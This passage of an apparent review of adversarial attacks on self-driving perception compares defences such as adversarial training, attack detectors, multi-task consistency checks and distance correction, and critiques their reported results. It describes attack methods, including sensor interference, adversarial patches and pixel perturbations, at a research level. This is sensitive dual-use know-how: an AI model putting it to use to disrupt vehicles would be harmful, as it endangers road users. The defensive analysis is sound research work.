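| Diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 | 8.4 | −4.1 | 1–2 s |
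| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | None |

Adversarial training had the best overall results here. Randomisation did about as well at close range but made distant vehicles seem over 20 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model is far too slow, since a car at 50 mph would travel at least 22 metres while the model repaired one frame.

But under random noise, which barely affected the original network, the retrained network underestimated distances between 60 and 80 metres by 43 metres on average. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that training for close range made the network less accurate at longer range. This goes beyond the evidence, because the error at that range was only 0.2 to 1.5 metres under the other three attacks. The outlier could come from a few bad frames or a mistake in the table, and finding out would require repeating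 the test.

An average error of 5 metres is still serious at close range. Individual errors may also be larger, since overestimates and underestimates cancel out in these averages.

### Stop signs and the choice of measure

For stop signs, Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced CAP-Attack with RP2, which designs a sticker-like pattern to work from different viewpoints. They also used SimBA, a black-box attack that tries small changes and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class, in some of the tests. In this table, the first figure is mAP and the second is recall, the share of signs found, both in percent:

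| Attack | Undefended | Median blurring | Diffusion model | Trained on RP2 | Trained on mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 / 63.1 | 94.6 / 89.9 | 99.5 / 98.0 | 55.1 / 54.5 | 90.6 / 96.7 |
| FGSM | 72.7 / 61.0 | 85.5 / 75.0 | 97.8 / 94.0 | 40.8 / 60.4 | 88.6 / 95.2 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1 / 89.3 | 98.8 / 94.8 | 99.5 / 99.3 | 88.1 / 87.6 | 87.9 / 97.6 |
| RP2 | 89.0 / 83.8 | 89.5 / 83.6 | 93.7 / 90.0 | – | 82.0 / 89.0 |

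Under Auto-PGD and RP2, training on mixed attacks lowered mAP by about 7 points but raised recall by 5 to 8 points. A developer who looked only at mAP would reject a detector that found more of the signs. Training on RP2 alone clearly failed, because it made the detector much worse against noise and FGSM.

They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image. The resulting detector kept mAP at about 99% on clean images but found only 52% to 59% of signs under FGSM, fewer than the undefended detector did.

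These tests don't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, because they include no clean-image scores for the adversarially trained networks. Random noise did far more damage to sign detection than Auto-PGD, which suggests that Auto-PGD was poorly matched to the detector or that the noise was much larger. The retrained networks also seem to have been tested on images prepared in advance, not on new attacks made against them, and the IPG results showed how much that can matter.

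### Driving scores in a closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated vehicle, so one bad decision affects every later frame, which can't happen with recorded video. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on two systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both systems combine camera images with LiDAR and learn to plan a path directly from sensor data, without first producing a conventional list of bounding boxes.

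The attacks affected only the cameras, and the attacker had no access to the driving system:

- Poltergeist uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- SNAL changes pixels within a budget of 4 or 8 to create false objects.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips in the image.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A vehicle that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and two vehicles scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18.

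These are the scores under Poltergeist:

| Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. The headline fall of over 99% comes from this result. Even blurring about two frames per second led to two collisions.

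The other attacks gave less consistent results. With a budget of 4, SNAL reduced Transfuser's score to 23.4 when it altered every frame but to 1.1 when it altered only every fourth. Under ESIA, Interfuser scored 100 in three settings, higher than without an attack. In the run without an attack, Interfuser committed no infractions but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

Part of this is probably chance. A tiny difference in steering can change the traffic the vehicle meets later, but all the runs used one 1,130-metre route, and Sahu and colleagues report no repeats. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss, but we can't tell from the smaller differences which attack or system is worse.

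A low driving score doesn't always mean a crash either. Under the strongest continuous ESIA attack, Transfuser recorded no infractions but scored 0.26 because it got stuck after about 3 metres, which is a very different failure from 11 collisions.

### Recognising an attack from the cameras

*AD²* also presents an attack detector, which Sahu and colleagues tested separately on recorded simulator images. The detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views and across two consecutive frames, since an attack may make them inconsistent. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers. One transformer then compares the cameras, and another compares the frames. The detector outputs either "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks.

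The detector made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, and took 0.16 ms per sample on a workstation graphics card. The best earlier method was 98.1% accurate. But the detector had trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and nobody tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It raised no false alarms in 1,780 benign samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence, even if the samples were independent. At 20 frames per second, that would be about 120 false alarms per hour.

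The closed-loop runs did not include the detector, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents collisions. The vehicle would need a safe response to an alarm, and stopping suddenly in traffic can be dangerous too. Sahu and colleagues leave a backup controller to future work.

### Checking whether perception tasks agree

A vehicle may already run several vision networks that should agree about the scene. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, by a team at Qualcomm, compares an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two detections match if their boxes have a high enough IoU (for example, 0.5) and the same class. With $M$ matches, $N_{\text{det}}$ objects from the detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ from the segmentation network, the consistency score simplifies to

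$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

Suppose the detector finds 10 objects, the other network finds 8, and 7 match. The score is 14/18 = 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects and only 3 match, the score falls to 6/48 = 0.125. The system raises an alarm when the score is below a chosen threshold.

The team attacked 1,000 BDD road scenes with 40-step PGD at a budget of 16. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random clean image gets a higher consistency score than a random attacked one. The best pairs of networks reached 99.9%, and all 30 pairs exceeded 85%. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar backbones. Attacks transferred between them but caused different errors in each, so their outputs still disagreed.

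The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so an AUC of 99.9% does not determine it. The team discusses the trade-off in choosing a threshold but gives no false-alarm rate for one that a vehicle might use.

An adaptive attack, designed to fool both networks while making their outputs alike, raised the average consistency score from 0.1 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images, and reduced the AUC to 0.95. It also reduced the detector's mAP to 1.2%. The check is therefore fairly hard to evade with an attack on the whole scene, but some very damaging images would get through.

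An attack that changes fewer detections might be harder to catch. If both networks find the same 20 objects and an attack hides one pedestrian from the detector, the score falls only from 1 to 38/39, or 0.97. The check works better when few objects are in view. In a road test with a printed stop sign, the detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network found it, so the system raised an alert. The vehicle logged the alert but did not act on it.

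The pair ran at 20 frames per second, compared with 11 for the team's Faster R-CNN version of RobustDet. The team also reports that their method detected 99.9% of attacked images, while RobustDet successfully handled 19%. The two percentages measure different things, because raising an alarm doesn't recover the missing objects. The same test adds to the doubts about RobustDet on road scenes, where it lowered clean mAP from 30.2% to 19.8% and reached only 6.2% under attack.

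### Correcting distance from recent history

If the system knows how far away an object was a moment ago and how fast the vehicle is moving, a sudden jump in distance is suspicious. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, use this to repair the distance from a depth camera:

1. A pre-trained forecasting model called Chronos predicts the distance from recent measurements.
2. A small network with 921 trainable parameters uses the prediction to compute a correction to the camera's distance.
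3. The system compares the camera with LiDAR. The more they disagree, the more of the correction it applies.

The output is $d + w\Delta$, where $d$ is the camera distance, $\Delta$ the correction and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the camera gives 2.4 metres and LiDAR gives 1.6, a disagreement of 0.8 metres. If the weight rises linearly from 0 at a disagreement of 0.2 metres to 1 at 1 metre, then $w = 0.75$. With a correction of −0.8 metres, the output is 2.4 + 0.75 × (−0.8) = 1.8 metres. The system corrects the camera distance instead of switching to LiDAR because the test vehicle's LiDAR was sparse and had a larger error than the corrected camera.

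With strong artificial corruption, the method had a root-mean-square error of 0.32, compared with 0.50 for Chronos alone. The "up to 35%" reduction in the abstract comes from this comparison, so it is the gain over another repair method rather than over the uncorrected camera.

Tsai and colleagues then drove a small research car indoors and overlaid a patch on the stop sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds when the car needed to brake. The car stopped correctly at 30 of 30 signs without an attack, 5 of 30 under attack and 24 of 30 with the correction. In the successful stops, the average braking delay was 0.16 seconds without an attack, 2.65 seconds under attack and 0.19 seconds with the correction. The reported numbers are not fully consistent, because ten runs with two stops each would give 20 stops per setting, not 30.

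Longer attacks succeeded much more often. Without a defence, a half-second attack succeeded in half of the trials, a one-second attack in 90% and a three-second attack in all of them. With the correction, most failures also came from three-second attacks, when the last good measurements were too old to support a reliable forecast. The patch had to cover at least 90% of the sign to work, so this test was closer to covering the sign than to disguising it.

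Each cycle took about 49 ms with the correction running on a separate server. In that time, the test car moves about 10 centimetres at its top test speed of 2 m/s, but a car at 50 mph moves about 1.1 metres. No false-alarm rate is reported for the driving tests, and no adaptive attack was tested. An attacker might change the distance slowly enough to stay below the disagreement threshold, or interfere with the LiDAR as well. If LiDAR data is missing, the method applies the full correction without checking it against a second sensor.

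### What commercial vehicles may do differently

None of these experiments put an adversarially trained detector in control of a vehicle and counted the crashes it prevented. The closed-loop tests also did not include latency attacks.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a similar gap in attack studies. Earlier work on hiding stop signs had measured the effect on the detector but not on the whole driving system. The paper introduced SysAdv, an attack that AdROD's developers later used. SysAdv takes the vehicle's motion and the rest of the system into account, and it raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. A tracker or planner that withstands current attacks may therefore do less well against one designed to account for it.

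Commercial systems can contain safeguards that researchers' models lack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and found that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the vehicle reaches it. An attack that hides the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If a patch hides a sign in 95% of frames and its failures are independent, it has a $0.95^{60} \approx 5\%$ chance of hiding the sign for 60 consecutive frames. The same memory could make a false sign more dangerous, since the system might retain a sign it detected only briefly.

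Some published attacks succeeded every time against a particular commercial function, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. That low rate doesn't show that the vehicles are secure against someone who obtains their software. Outside researchers usually can't see the weights, replace the detector with a more robust one or check how the planner responds to a missing object. The manufacturer can run those tests, but others would find it hard to verify a good result.
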